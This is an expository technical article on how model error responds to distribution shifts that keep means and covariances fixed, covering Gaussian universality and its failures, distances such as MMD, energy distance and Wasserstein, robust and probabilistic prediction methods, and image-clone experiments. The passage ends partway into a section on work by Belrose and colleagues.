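A linear model with hundreds of inputs adds up hundreds of terms. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms is close to normal if none of them dominates, even when the individual terms are not normal. The distribution of the model's score then depends almost entirely on its mean and variance, which depend only on the means and covariances of the inputs. Those two moments can therefore be enough even for error rates.

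Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to 100 independent inputs and has an average margin of 3 standard deviations. If the inputs change from normal to Laplace with the same means and variances, the error rate rises from 0.135% to about 0.145%. If the classifier used only one input, the same shift would raise the error rate to 0.72%. The normal approximation gets worse for very rare errors. At a margin of 5 standard deviations, the shift with 100 inputs nearly doubles the error rate, from 0.29 to 0.53 per million.

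The weights matter as much as the number of inputs. If one Laplace input accounts for half the variance of the score and many small inputs account for the rest, the error rate at a margin of 3 is 0.34%, no matter how many small inputs there are.

This example treats the weights as fixed. In practice they are learned from training data, and when there are about as many inputs as samples, they depend on those data in complicated ways. Results known as Gaussian universality show that, in this setting, replacing the data with normal data of the same mean and covariance leaves a model's training or test error nearly unchanged.

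*Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proves such a result for random-feature models. These are neural networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. The proof assumes that the random weights are normally distributed and restricts the hidden layer's nonlinear function. This restriction excludes the rectified linear unit, for example, although Hu and Lu expect the result to hold there too and their simulation supports this.

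Their approach also requires the training objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a minimum rate in every direction. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, remove that requirement. They define a domain of Gaussianity, a set of weight vectors for which the score of a new data point is approximately normally distributed. For independent inputs, this can be the set of vectors of limited length in which every weight is close to 0.

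Their main theorem states that when the weights are restricted to this set, the lowest achievable training loss is nearly the same for the original data as for normal data with the same mean and covariance. The theorem assumes that the numbers of inputs and samples grow in proportion, that the tails of the scores fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution, and that the loss is reasonably smooth. They prove the same for the test error under further conditions.

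The paper also gives two examples in which universality fails even though the means and covariances match. In the first, each data point has a single non-zero input, in a random position and with a random sign, and every weight must have the same absolute value. The absolute value of the score is then always 1, whereas for normal data its average can be 0.80 or lower.

In the second example, every input is independently +1 or −1, and the loss is 0 when the score is exactly 1 or −1. A model can reach a loss of 0 by putting all its weight on one input. With normally distributed inputs and enough samples, the loss stays above a fixed positive number. The ±1 inputs are independent and numerous, but the best model uses only one of them, so its score does not average over many inputs.

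These theorems compare a model trained on non-normal data with another model trained on normal data. In a distribution shift, the model stays the same while the data change, but the definition of the domain of Gaussianity covers this case too. If a model's weights lie in the domain for both the old and the new distribution, and the two distributions have the same mean and covariance, the scores have nearly the same distribution before and after the shift. If the loss also depends on the outcome, the joint distribution of the score and the outcome needs to stay nearly the same.

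### When averaging fails

Averaging doesn't help if all the inputs share a random scale, as they do under a multivariate t distribution. In a financial crisis, for instance, most share prices swing more widely at the same time, so a portfolio of 400 shares can have tails as fat as those of a single share. The score of a linear model with multivariate t inputs follows a t distribution with the same degrees of freedom, however many inputs there are. The error rates in the earlier table therefore apply equally to classifiers with one such input and with 400. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) discusses earlier work by El Karoui and by Adomaityte and colleagues in which a model's performance depends on the distribution of this shared scale.

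Mai and Liao's own results show that universality can fail even without a shared scale. In their model, the inputs are weighted sums of independent factors. A few informative factors have different averages in the two classes, and the rest are pure noise. A factor of the first kind equals $ys + e$, where $y$ is the class (+1 or −1), $s$ is the strength of the signal, and $e$ is noise with mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. With many samples and inputs, the trained classifier's score behaves like

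$$ym + \sigma\tilde{e} + \sum_{k=1}^{q}\psi_k e_k,$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is standard normal, $q$ is the number of informative factors, and $m$, $\sigma$ and the $\psi_k$ are constants. The normal term comes from the many noise factors, whose shapes average out. The noise in the informative factors doesn't average out, because a good classifier has to rely on those factors.

Mai and Liao prove that the classifier's accuracy matches that on normal data with the same class means and covariances only if the noise in the informative factors is normal. They checked this with 600 samples, 200 inputs and one informative factor with $s = \sqrt{2}$. The scores in each class were normal when the informative factor's noise was normal and the other 199 factors were uniform, but not when they swapped the two distributions.

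In this example, a classifier that has learned to use only the informative factor has an error rate of 7.9% if the noise is normal, 9.2% if it is uniform and 6.8% if it is Laplace. If the noise is always +1 or −1, the classifier makes no errors, because the signal is stronger than the noise. For the least favourable symmetric distribution, the error rate can reach 25%. The means and variances are the same in all five cases, and adding more noise inputs wouldn't bring the error rates closer together.

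Mai and Liao prove that a classifier trained with squared error is nearly the same whether or not the informative factors are normal. Skewness and tails in the training data therefore have little effect on the classifier, although they still affect its error rate. The classifier also can't exploit those features of the data. In one simulation with 800 samples and a two-valued informative factor, training with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, gave higher accuracy than squared error with the best possible penalty, but it had no such advantage on normal data with the same mean and covariance.

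Mai and Liao found the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using 512 training images. For classes 4 and 5, the informative factors were clearly skewed, and accuracy on real images differed a lot from accuracy on artificial normal data with the same class means and covariances. For classes 3 and 7, the factors were closer to normal, and the two accuracies were closer to each other. When they trained a classifier for classes 4 and 5 on the artificial data with squared error, it did practically as well on real images as one trained on real images. With the logistic loss, the two classifiers performed differently.

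Scores can be non-normal even if the raw inputs are normal. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also studies random-feature models, but lets the numbers of features and samples grow with the square of the number of inputs. If the outcome is a quadratic function of one direction in the inputs, the model learns this function, and its score contains a term proportional to $(G^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where $G$ is standard normal. That expression has mean 0 and variance 1, but a skewness of 2.8.

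In simulations with 50 inputs and 1,250 samples, Wen and colleagues compared an outcome that depended on a single direction with one that spread the same kinds of terms randomly over all directions. The normal approximation gave the same predictions for both. These were right for the spread-out outcome under every combination of training and test loss, but for the single-direction outcome only when both losses were squared error. They also prove that the approximation works for a large class of outcomes if it keeps the few important directions as they are and replaces only the rest of the features with normal variables.

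*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar decomposition for a wider range of data. The score is approximately the sum of the average model's score and an independent normal term. This sum is normal only if the average model's score is normal. Some of these results rest on an unproven extension of a theorem about normal data, so the evidence for them is partly numerical.

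One of their simulations trained a linear model on 50 samples with 30 independent inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution, using a mixture of squared and absolute error as the loss. When the loss was squared error alone, normal data with the same mean and covariance predicted the test error correctly, even though the scores were visibly not normal. The prediction failed once the loss included some absolute error.

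An analyst can partly check for this problem before outcomes arrive, because the scores can be calculated from the inputs alone. If the scores in a new environment have the same mean and variance as before but a different shape, averaging has not removed the effect of the higher moments.

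## Methods that use whole distributions instead of two moments

If distribution shifts can still cause harm when the mean and covariance are fixed, an obvious remedy is to limit how far the whole distribution can move. The analyst must then choose a distance between distributions, and this choice determines which losses the limit offers protection for.

Many distances have the form

$$D(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|E_P[f] - E_Q[f]\big|,$$

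where $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of test functions. If a model's loss, as a function of the data, equals $c$ times a function in the class, its expected value under $P$ and $Q$ differs by at most $c\,D(P, Q)$. If no multiple of the loss is in the class, the distance may be zero while the expected loss changes. A limit on means and covariances is an example. Its test functions are quadratics, so it protects a linear model under squared error but not the model that clips its predictions at −3 and 3.

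### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes its test functions from a kernel $k(x, y)$, which scores the similarity of two data points. The test functions are weighted sums $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,k(x_i, x)$, and limits of such sums, whose size $\|f\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,k(x_i, x_j)}$ is at most 1. The largest difference in averages then has a simple formula:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E[k(X, X')] + E[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,E[k(X, Y)],$$

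where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. An analyst can estimate it by averaging the kernel over pairs of data points.

With the quadratic kernel $(1 + x^\top y)^2$, the test functions are quadratics. For a single variable, expanding the square gives

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = 2\,(E[X] - E[Y])^2 + (E[X^2] - E[Y^2])^2,$$

so this version detects only the first two moments. It is zero for the normal and Laplace distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. With the fourth-degree kernel $(1 + xy)^4$, the MMD between them is 3, the difference between their fourth moments.

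With the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x - y\|^2/(2h^2)}$ with width $h$, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The squared MMD is a weighted average, over all frequencies, of the squared differences between the two distributions' average sines and cosines. Every frequency has a positive weight, and the average sines and cosines at all frequencies completely determine a distribution. For the normal and Laplace pair, the MMD is 0.08 when $h = 1$.

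Some losses are a constant plus a test function of this kernel. One is $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the error $r$ grows. Its test function has size 1, so when the errors change from normal to Laplace, the expected loss can change by at most 0.08. The expected loss falls by 0.05, from 0.29 to 0.24. Squared error is not such a loss, because it is unbounded and Gaussian-kernel test functions of any size are bounded.

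### Energy distance

The energy distance compares the average gap between draws from different distributions with the average gap between draws from the same one. *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) defines it as

$$D(P, Q) = \sqrt{2\,E\|U - V\| - E\|U - U'\| - E\|V - V'\|},$$

with $U, U'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $V, V'$ from $Q$. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and there is no kernel width to choose. *Reverse Markov Learning* (2025) describes it as a variant of MMD. For the normal and Laplace pair, the three averages are 1.100, 1.128 and 1.061, and the distance is 0.107.

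For a single variable, *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) gives the identity

$$D^2(P, Q) = 2\int \big(F_P(t) - F_Q(t)\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $F_P(t)$ is the probability of a value of at most $t$ under $P$. Integration by parts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turn this into a limit on losses:

$$\big|E_P[f] - E_Q[f]\big| \le D(P, Q)\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\int f'(t)^2\,dt}.$$

If a courier company caps absolute errors at 3, the square root of the integral is $\sqrt{3}$, so a change from normal to Laplace errors can alter the average loss by at most 0.19. The actual change is 0.10. For squared error, the integral is infinite, so there is no limit.

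### Wasserstein distance and Gelbrich's bound

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, as if it were a pile of sand. The version of order 2 uses the mean squared distance moved:

$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \inf\,E\|U - V\|^2,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing draws $U$ from $P$ with draws $V$ from $Q$. For one variable, the cheapest plan keeps the values in order, moving the lowest percentile to the lowest and so on.

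Gelbrich (1990) proved a lower bound that uses only the means and covariances:

$$W_2^2(P, Q) \ge \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For one variable, the right-hand side is $(\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2 + (\sigma_P - \sigma_Q)^2$, and the proof is short. The mean squared distance moved is $(\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2$ minus twice the covariance of $U$ and $V$, and that covariance is at most $\sigma_P\sigma_Q$. The bound is exact when both distributions are normal, or elliptical with the same radial shape. For the normal and Laplace pair the bound is zero, although $W_2$ is 0.19.

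The table compares three shifts from a standard normal distribution of heating. In the last one, 1% of households, chosen at random, move to 10 units above or below the usual level. The final column lists the loss of the prediction $1.3X$ under the cubic gas tariff. This loss was 0.06 before the shift.

| Shift | MMD, quadratic kernel | MMD, Gaussian kernel | Energy distance | $W_2$ | Loss of $1.3X$ |
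|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Laplace, same mean and variance | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Mean rises by 0.142 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1% of values move to ±10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 94 |

The first two shifts have the same energy distance, but only the first does much harm. The third is by far the most harmful and doubles the mean square of the heating, yet it is the smallest of the three by both the energy distance and the Gaussian-kernel MMD. These two distances can detect any change in a distribution, but they give little weight to rare, extreme values. Replacing a limit on second moments with a small limit on either distance would therefore add protection against changes in the middle of the distribution but remove it against larger variances.

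### Training against a ball of distributions

A robust method can take as its robustness set every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the training data. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, study such balls for MMD. By the definition of MMD,

$$\sup_{P:\;\text{MMD}(P, P_0) \le \rho} E_P[\ell] \;\le\; E_{P_0}[\ell] + \rho\,\|\ell\|,$$

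where $P_0$ is the training distribution and $\|\ell\|$ is the size of the loss in the kernel's sense. They show that training against the ball is roughly equivalent to adding this size as a penalty. If the radius is large enough to allow for sampling error, the ball contains the distribution that produced the data, so the bound also limits the loss on new data from the same source.

The guarantee covers all shifts within the radius, including changes in skewness and tails, but only for losses of finite size. With a Gaussian kernel and squared error, the worst case is infinite for any positive radius, because a tiny share of the data can move arbitrarily far while barely changing the MMD. With a quadratic kernel, the ball only limits the first two moments, as in moment-based robust optimisation.

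Wasserstein balls suit squared error better. Let a linear model's error be $w^\top Z$, with weights $w = (-b, 1)$, and let $M$ be the second-moment matrix of the training data. Moving the data by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\rho$ changes the root-mean-square error by at most $\rho\|w\|$. Moving each point in the direction of $w$, in proportion to its error, achieves exactly that. Hence

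$$\sup_{P:\;W_2(P, P_0) \le \rho} E_P[(w^\top Z)^2] = \Big(\sqrt{w^\top M w} + \rho\,\|w\|\Big)^2.$$

The right-hand side depends on the training distribution only through $M$. Normal and Laplace training data with the same second moments therefore have the same worst case and the same best slopes. So for a linear model under squared error, the ball gives no more protection than a limit on second moments could.

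Using a Wasserstein ball can also be far too cautious, as Shen and colleagues warned about plain distances. In the gas-bill example with normal noise, a normal intervention of mean square 3.125 puts the test distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 2.05 from the reference environment. The best slope for the smallest ball that contains the test distribution is 0.50, compared with 2.12 for DRIG. Without an intervention, the ball's slope has a loss of 4.75 and DRIG's has 0.89. Even under the intervention the ball was built to include, the losses are 11.8 and 0.94. The ball's slope also has to allow for distributions that no landlord could produce, such as ones where bills change while the heating stays the same.

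Wasserstein balls can add protection for nonlinear models. The clipped model's overshoot beyond ±3 changes by at most one unit when the input moves by one unit, so its root-mean-square value rises by at most the ball's radius, $\rho$. A ball of radius 0.19 around the normal distribution is just large enough to include the Laplace distribution, and within it the clipped model's loss can't exceed 0.046. The limit was 1 with only the mean and variance fixed, and the actual loss under Laplace inputs is 0.014. But the ball doesn't limit the loss for the cubic tariff. The loss of the linear model $1.3X$ grows like $X^6$, and moving a share $p$ of households by $\rho/\sqrt{p}$ keeps the distribution inside the ball while adding a loss of roughly $0.01\,\rho^6/p^2$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

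### Predicting a distribution

Instead of changing the robustness set, an analyst can change the model so that it predicts a distribution, such as "80% chance of a bill under £100", instead of one number. A proper scoring rule is a loss for such forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The logarithmic score, or minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is the best known. The energy score is another:

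$$S(P, y) = E\|U - y\| - \tfrac{1}{2}E\|U - U'\|.$$

The expected energy score of a wrong forecast exceeds that of the right one by half the squared energy distance between them. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the forecast is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the excess is only 0.006.

Predicting distributions does not by itself make a model sensitive to higher moments. If the forecast is always normal with constant variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithmic score is a constant plus $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is the error, so it is equivalent to squared error. When the errors change from normal to Laplace, both with variance 1, the expected score stays at 1.42, although a Laplace forecast could now lower it to 1.35.

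The intervals in such a forecast can still miss too many outcomes. If outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, a 90% interval misses 9.8% of them, slightly fewer than intended. But a 99% interval misses 2.6%, and a 99.9% interval misses nearly 1%, about ten times the intended rate.

### Distributional anchor regression

Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, extend anchor regression to forecasts of this kind. Their transformation models write the probability that the outcome is at most $y$ as

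$$P(Y \le y \mid x) = F_Z(h(y \mid x)),$$

where $F_Z$ is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal one, and $h$ is an increasing function of $y$ that the data determine. In their main version, $h$ is a flexible curve in $y$ plus a linear function of the inputs. A curved $h$ allows skewed forecasts, in which the inputs affect the spread and skewness as well as the mean. The models can also handle censored outcomes, such as a hospital stay known only to have lasted more than 30 days.

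To penalise the average error in each environment, as anchor regression does, Kook and colleagues need a substitute for the error, and they use the score residual. They add a constant $\alpha$ to the transformation and measure how fast the log-likelihood changes with $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$. With a normal forecast of constant variance, this gives the ordinary error divided by its standard deviation. When the anchor $A$ is a label, the method minimises

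$$-E[\text{log-likelihood}] + \xi\,E\big[(E[r \mid A])^2\big],$$

where $r$ is now the score residual. In the normal case, this is equivalent to anchor regression with $\xi = (\gamma - 1)/2$.

The penalty therefore acts on a first moment, even though the model predicts a whole distribution. As $\xi$ grows without limit, the residuals become uncorrelated with the anchor. Kook and colleagues prove that the mean residual then stays the same under every intervention on the anchor, provided that mean is linear in the anchor, as it always is when the anchor is a set of labels. They note that the result does not cover higher moments of the residuals, whereas linear anchor regression can keep the whole residual distribution the same. If two hospitals have the same average residual, the penalty is zero even when the residuals at one have much fatter tails.

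The method was tested on house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with towns as anchors, by leaving out one town at a time and predicting its prices from the other 91. Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End were consistently the hardest to predict. Strengthening the penalty improved the logarithmic score for these towns up to a point, but made predictions worse for most others. With a penalty strength $\xi$ between 1 and 10, the normal linear model's worst-case score improved noticeably, while its scores for other towns worsened only slightly.

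For the Beacon Hill tracts, the penalised models predicted flatter distributions, with more probability on prices above $50,000. This is desirable in a robust forecast, but it isn't evidence of protection against shifts in higher moments, because the towns also differed in their means and covariances, and a normal linear model improved about as much as a model with skewed forecasts.

### Why a forecast can't score the same under every shift

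A point prediction can have the same loss under every intervention on the inputs, as the causal slope did for the gas bill. Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, ask whether a forecast of the whole distribution can have the same property when the spread also depends on the inputs:

$$Y = \mu(X) + \sigma(X)\,\varepsilon_Y.$$

They prove that, in general, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the correct forecast the same expected score under every intervention. Their theorem assumes that $\varepsilon_Y$ is standard normal, that one input sets the mean and another the standard deviation, that both can take any possible value, and that an intervention can fix the inputs at any values.

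No strictly proper scoring rule can give the correct forecast the same expected score under every intervention. An intervention that fixes the inputs can give the outcome any mean and standard deviation. Suppose the correct forecast had the same expected score $c$ in every case. Consider normal outcomes with variance 1 whose means follow a standard normal distribution. Taken together, these outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so always forecasting that distribution would score $c$ on average. But that forecast is wrong for each separate mean, so under a strictly proper rule it scores strictly worse than $c$ each time. Its average would then also be worse than $c$, which is a contradiction.

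The expected score can be made constant again by restricting the shifts. Henzi and colleagues calculate how the score of the correct forecast depends on $\sigma(X)$ under six scoring rules. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is a constant plus $E[\log\sigma(X)]$. If $\sigma(x) = e^{g^\top x}$, the second term is $g^\top E[X]$, so the expected score stays the same whenever the mean of $X$ stays fixed or moves at right angles to $g$, however the covariances, skewness and tails of $X$ change.

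The measured effect of a shift depends strongly on the score. With $\sigma(x) = e^x$ and independent noise, changing the inputs from normal to Laplace leaves the correct forecast's expected logarithmic score at 1.42. Its expected energy score, which for one variable is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), rises from 0.93 to 1.13. The expected squared error of the forecast's mean becomes infinite.

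Henzi and colleagues prove that the correct forecast's 90% prediction interval contains at least 90% of outcomes under any intervention on the inputs $X$. This is because an outcome falls inside the interval exactly when $\varepsilon_Y$ lies between two fixed values, and an intervention on $X$ doesn't change how often that happens. The coverage is an average over all cases, so the interval may be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others. The result also assumes that the shape of $\varepsilon_Y$ stays the same. A change from normal to Laplace noise would affect coverage as described earlier.

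### Invariant probabilistic prediction

To find a forecast with a constant score, their method, invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP), minimises

$$\sum_e \omega^e R^e(\theta) + \lambda\,D\big(R^1(\theta), \ldots, R^E(\theta)\big),$$

where $R^e$ is the average score in training environment $e$, and $D$ is zero only when all the scores are equal. Henzi and colleagues use the variance of the scores for $D$ and the smallest $\lambda$ at which a statistical test finds no significant difference between environments. With enough data, the method recovers the right parameters if one forecast has the lowest score among those that score equally in every environment. Like DRIG, it compares one average loss per environment, so two environments with differently shaped distributions can look the same to it.

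In simulations with five normal inputs, Henzi and colleagues changed the variances, the correlations, or the means at right angles to $g$. IPP had a lower worst-case score across these changes than the same model without the penalty, and its score hardly varied when the penalty was large and there was enough data. The model without the penalty performed better when the test data matched the training data. None of the test shifts described changed the shape of the input distribution while keeping its mean and covariance.

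They also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in single cells. The training data included 11,485 untreated cells and nine environments in which an intervention targeted one of the nine genes. They tested on the 50 of more than 400 other environments that had the largest energy distance from the training data. IPP had smaller errors than distributional anchor regression and, for point predictions, than anchor regression and DRIG, especially in the worst environments. Its advantage can't be credited to higher moments, because a large energy distance can come from a change in the means alone.

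*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) lists only two earlier studies of robust probabilistic prediction in the causal literature. One presents Kook and colleagues' method, and the other penalises the variance of a score across environments, as IPP does. More recently, *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) builds on engression, which generates outcomes from the inputs and random noise and trains the generator with the energy score.

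*Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* bounds engression's error in energy distance, averaged over the inputs. The bound applies to learning a distribution from a sample, but doesn't cover shifts in the test distribution. No version of anchor regression or DRIG yet seems to use MMD or energy distance to define its robustness set. Such a method would need to keep DRIG's focus on the directions in which the training environments differed.

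### Searching for harmful shifts in chosen statistics

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a method for finding which plausible shifts would most harm an existing model. The method describes shifts by a few numbers $\delta$, with $\delta = 0$ for the training distribution, and searches within stated limits for the values that give the highest loss. It does not require a particular loss or type of model.

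In the paper's running example, a model diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. A test order is itself a sign of disease, so a new testing policy could mislead the model. Two numbers, together called $\delta$, describe the new policy by giving the changes in the log-odds of testing sick patients and healthy patients. Without limits on $\delta$, the worst policy for the model is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would do this, and limiting $\delta$ rules it out.

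The method changes one or more conditional distributions and keeps the rest fixed. Each changed distribution must belong to an exponential family, meaning that its density is proportional to a base density times $e^{\eta^\top T(W)}$, where $T(W)$ lists the statistics that can shift. A shift adds a term to $\eta$ that depends on a parameter $\delta$. The new distribution is a reweighted version of the training distribution, so the analyst can estimate the loss under the shift by reweighting the training data, but the estimate becomes unreliable when some weights are large. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic function of $\delta$, which also makes the worst shift much easier to find. In a task that classified gender from images, the approximation found shifts that were more harmful than those found by reweighting, and took far less time.

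The general idea can target kurtosis directly. Start with standard normal heating and multiply its density by

$$1 + \delta\,(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3).$$

For $\delta$ between 0 and 1/6 the result is a valid distribution, and its mean, variance and skewness do not depend on $\delta$. Only the even moments from the fourth up change, and the kurtosis is $3 + 24\delta$. Any linear model of a linear mechanism has the same squared error for every $\delta$, but under the cubic tariff the model $1.3X$ has a loss of $0.06 + 2.16\,\delta$. An analyst would see from this formula, without any test data, that the model is sensitive to kurtosis.

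At $\delta = 1/8$ the kurtosis is 6, the same as for the Laplace distribution, but the loss is 0.33 instead of 0.63 because the sixth moment is 60 instead of 90. The search finds the worst shift in the chosen family, and a shift outside the family can be worse. This family also lacks the exponential form that Thams and colleagues require. With $T = X^4$, their form can only make the tails of normal data lighter, since $e^{\delta x^4}$ with a positive $\delta$ grows faster than the normal density falls. To study heavier tails, an analyst could use a bounded statistic, such as whether $X$ is more than 3 from its mean, but the reweighted data still couldn't contain values that the training sample lacks.

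### What whole distributions cost

Extending the list of moments, the alternative to using a distance between distributions, quickly becomes impractical. With $p$ variables, there are $\binom{p + k - 1}{k}$ distinct products of order $k$. For 100 variables, that is 5,050 second-order, 171,700 third-order and 4,421,275 fourth-order products. A few thousand observations are too few to estimate millions of averages reliably, and heavy tails make the higher-order averages especially noisy.

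Kernels avoid listing every product of the variables. The fourth-degree kernel needs one dot product per pair of points, however many products it covers. But comparing two samples of 1,000 points still takes about two million pairs, and the sampling error remains. With the Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD between the normal and Laplace distributions is 0.0066. The estimate for two samples of 128 values from the same normal distribution is that large on average if the analyst averages over all pairs, including each point paired with itself.

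The kernel width also has to suit the data. For 100 independent standard normal inputs, two typical points are about 14 units apart, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives them a similarity of $e^{-100}$. Almost every pair of distinct points then has a similarity near zero, so the estimate carries almost no information about how the distributions differ.

The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem with sample size. In the same 100 dimensions, a point in one sample of 1,000 is typically about 11 units from the nearest point in another sample of 1,000 from the same distribution, so the distance between the two samples is at least about 11. Raising the mean of every input by one standard deviation moves the distribution itself by only 10. A radius large enough to allow for sampling error would also include that shift and every other shift of the same size, and a model that had to withstand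 all of them could hardly use its inputs.

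## Experiments that keep two moments and change the rest

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 use artificial data to change the higher moments while keeping the means and covariances fixed. They test neural networks, mostly on images. An image is a list of pixel brightnesses, so the mean of a set of images is an average picture, and the covariances show which pixels tend to be bright together. Images drawn from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances are cloudy patches of colour with no recognisable objects.

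### Clones of an image collection

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, built several artificial copies, or clones, of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For one clone, they fitted a normal distribution to each class, which kept the class's means and covariances and removed its other structure. The match isn't exact, because they clipped pixel values to the allowed range. They also appear to have sampled the three colour channels separately, which would lose the covariances between colours.

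An obvious next step would be a clone that also has the right third-order structure and nothing beyond it, but no such distribution exists. The reason involves cumulants, which are moments with the contribution of the lower orders removed. For one variable, they are the coefficients $\kappa_n$ in

$$\log E[e^{tX}] = \kappa_1 t + \kappa_2\frac{t^2}{2!} + \kappa_3\frac{t^3}{3!} + \kappa_4\frac{t^4}{4!} + \cdots$$

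The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. If these are 0 and 1, the third is the skewness and the fourth is the kurtosis minus 3. For a normal distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero. Refinetti and colleagues cite a theorem that the series of cumulants has one term, two terms or infinitely many, so it can't stop at the third.

They therefore used image generators for the other clones. For the second clone, they trained ten generative adversarial networks (GANs), one per class. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Ordinary GANs produced attractive images with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means, but a version based on the Wasserstein distance came close to the correct values for both. Other researchers had made the third clone, cifar5m, by sampling images from a diffusion model and labelling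 them with a separate classifier.

Refinetti and colleagues then trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on the real images and on each clone, and tested it on real images throughout. Each training step adjusts the weights using 128 images. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

| Training images | What they share with the real images | Steps for which accuracy matches training on real images |
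|---|---|---|
| Normal clone | Class means and covariances | About 50 |
| GAN clone | Approximate class means and covariances, some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | The most higher-order structure of the three | About 2,000 |

In the first 50 of about 78,000 training steps, or 6,400 images, the network learned nothing useful from real pictures that it couldn't have learned from the normal clone. Four other kinds of network learned in the same order, as did a ResNet18 pretrained on a much larger image collection. The evidence was weaker for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because the deeper networks trained on the normal clone fell behind very early in training.

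The higher-order structure mattered a great deal for most of these networks. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) cites a drop in test accuracy of up to 65% when the training images lack it. The simplest network, however, did better on real images after training on the normal clone than on the GAN clone, perhaps because the normal clone's means and covariances were more precise.

These comparisons change the training data, but Refinetti and colleagues also changed the test data in one check. A ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on real test images classified only 80% of the GAN images correctly, so its error rate more than tripled even though the class means and covariances were close to those of the real images. Part of that increase may come from flaws in the generator, since an image it produced as a cat may not be recognizable as one.

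### A linear classifier that depends on the fourth cumulant

A linear model that predicts class labels of 0 and 1 has the same squared error on real images as on any clone with exactly the same class means and covariances, by the quadratic identity. Its accuracy can still differ between the two, and the most accurate linear classifier can also be different.

Refinetti and colleagues show this with a single artificial neuron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function. Two of the inputs are the coordinates of a point in one of two rectangles, one per class, and the other inputs are normally distributed noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles perfectly.

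They worked out how the weights change during training. If $m$ is the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within the classes, the weights first point in the direction of $m$, and then in the direction of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1}m.$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the best linear classifier for two normal classes with the same covariance, but it makes errors on the rectangles. A further correction that depends on the fourth cumulants within the classes then moves the boundary towards the perfect one. A neuron trained on a normal clone of the rectangles never gets this correction, so it stops at the linear discriminant.

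To get a sense of the size of the effect, suppose a farm sorts avocados into ripe and unripe by softness and darkness, each spread evenly within a class. Softness runs from 2 to 6 among unripe avocados and from 6 to 10 among ripe ones. Darkness runs from 2 to 6 among unripe ones and from 4 to 8 among ripe ones. Within each class, softness and darkness are unrelated. The linear discriminant gives softness twice the weight of darkness.

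| Classifier | Error rate, evenly spread | Error rate, normal with the same means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Softness only, threshold at 6 | 0% | 4.2% |

A farm that chose its classifier on normal data would pick the linear discriminant. If the data then became evenly spread, the discriminant would have a lower error rate but would no longer be the better classifier.

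### Training on real images and testing on matched ones

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones, reversing the main design of Refinetti and colleagues. Their design is closer to what happens when a shift affects a model already in use.

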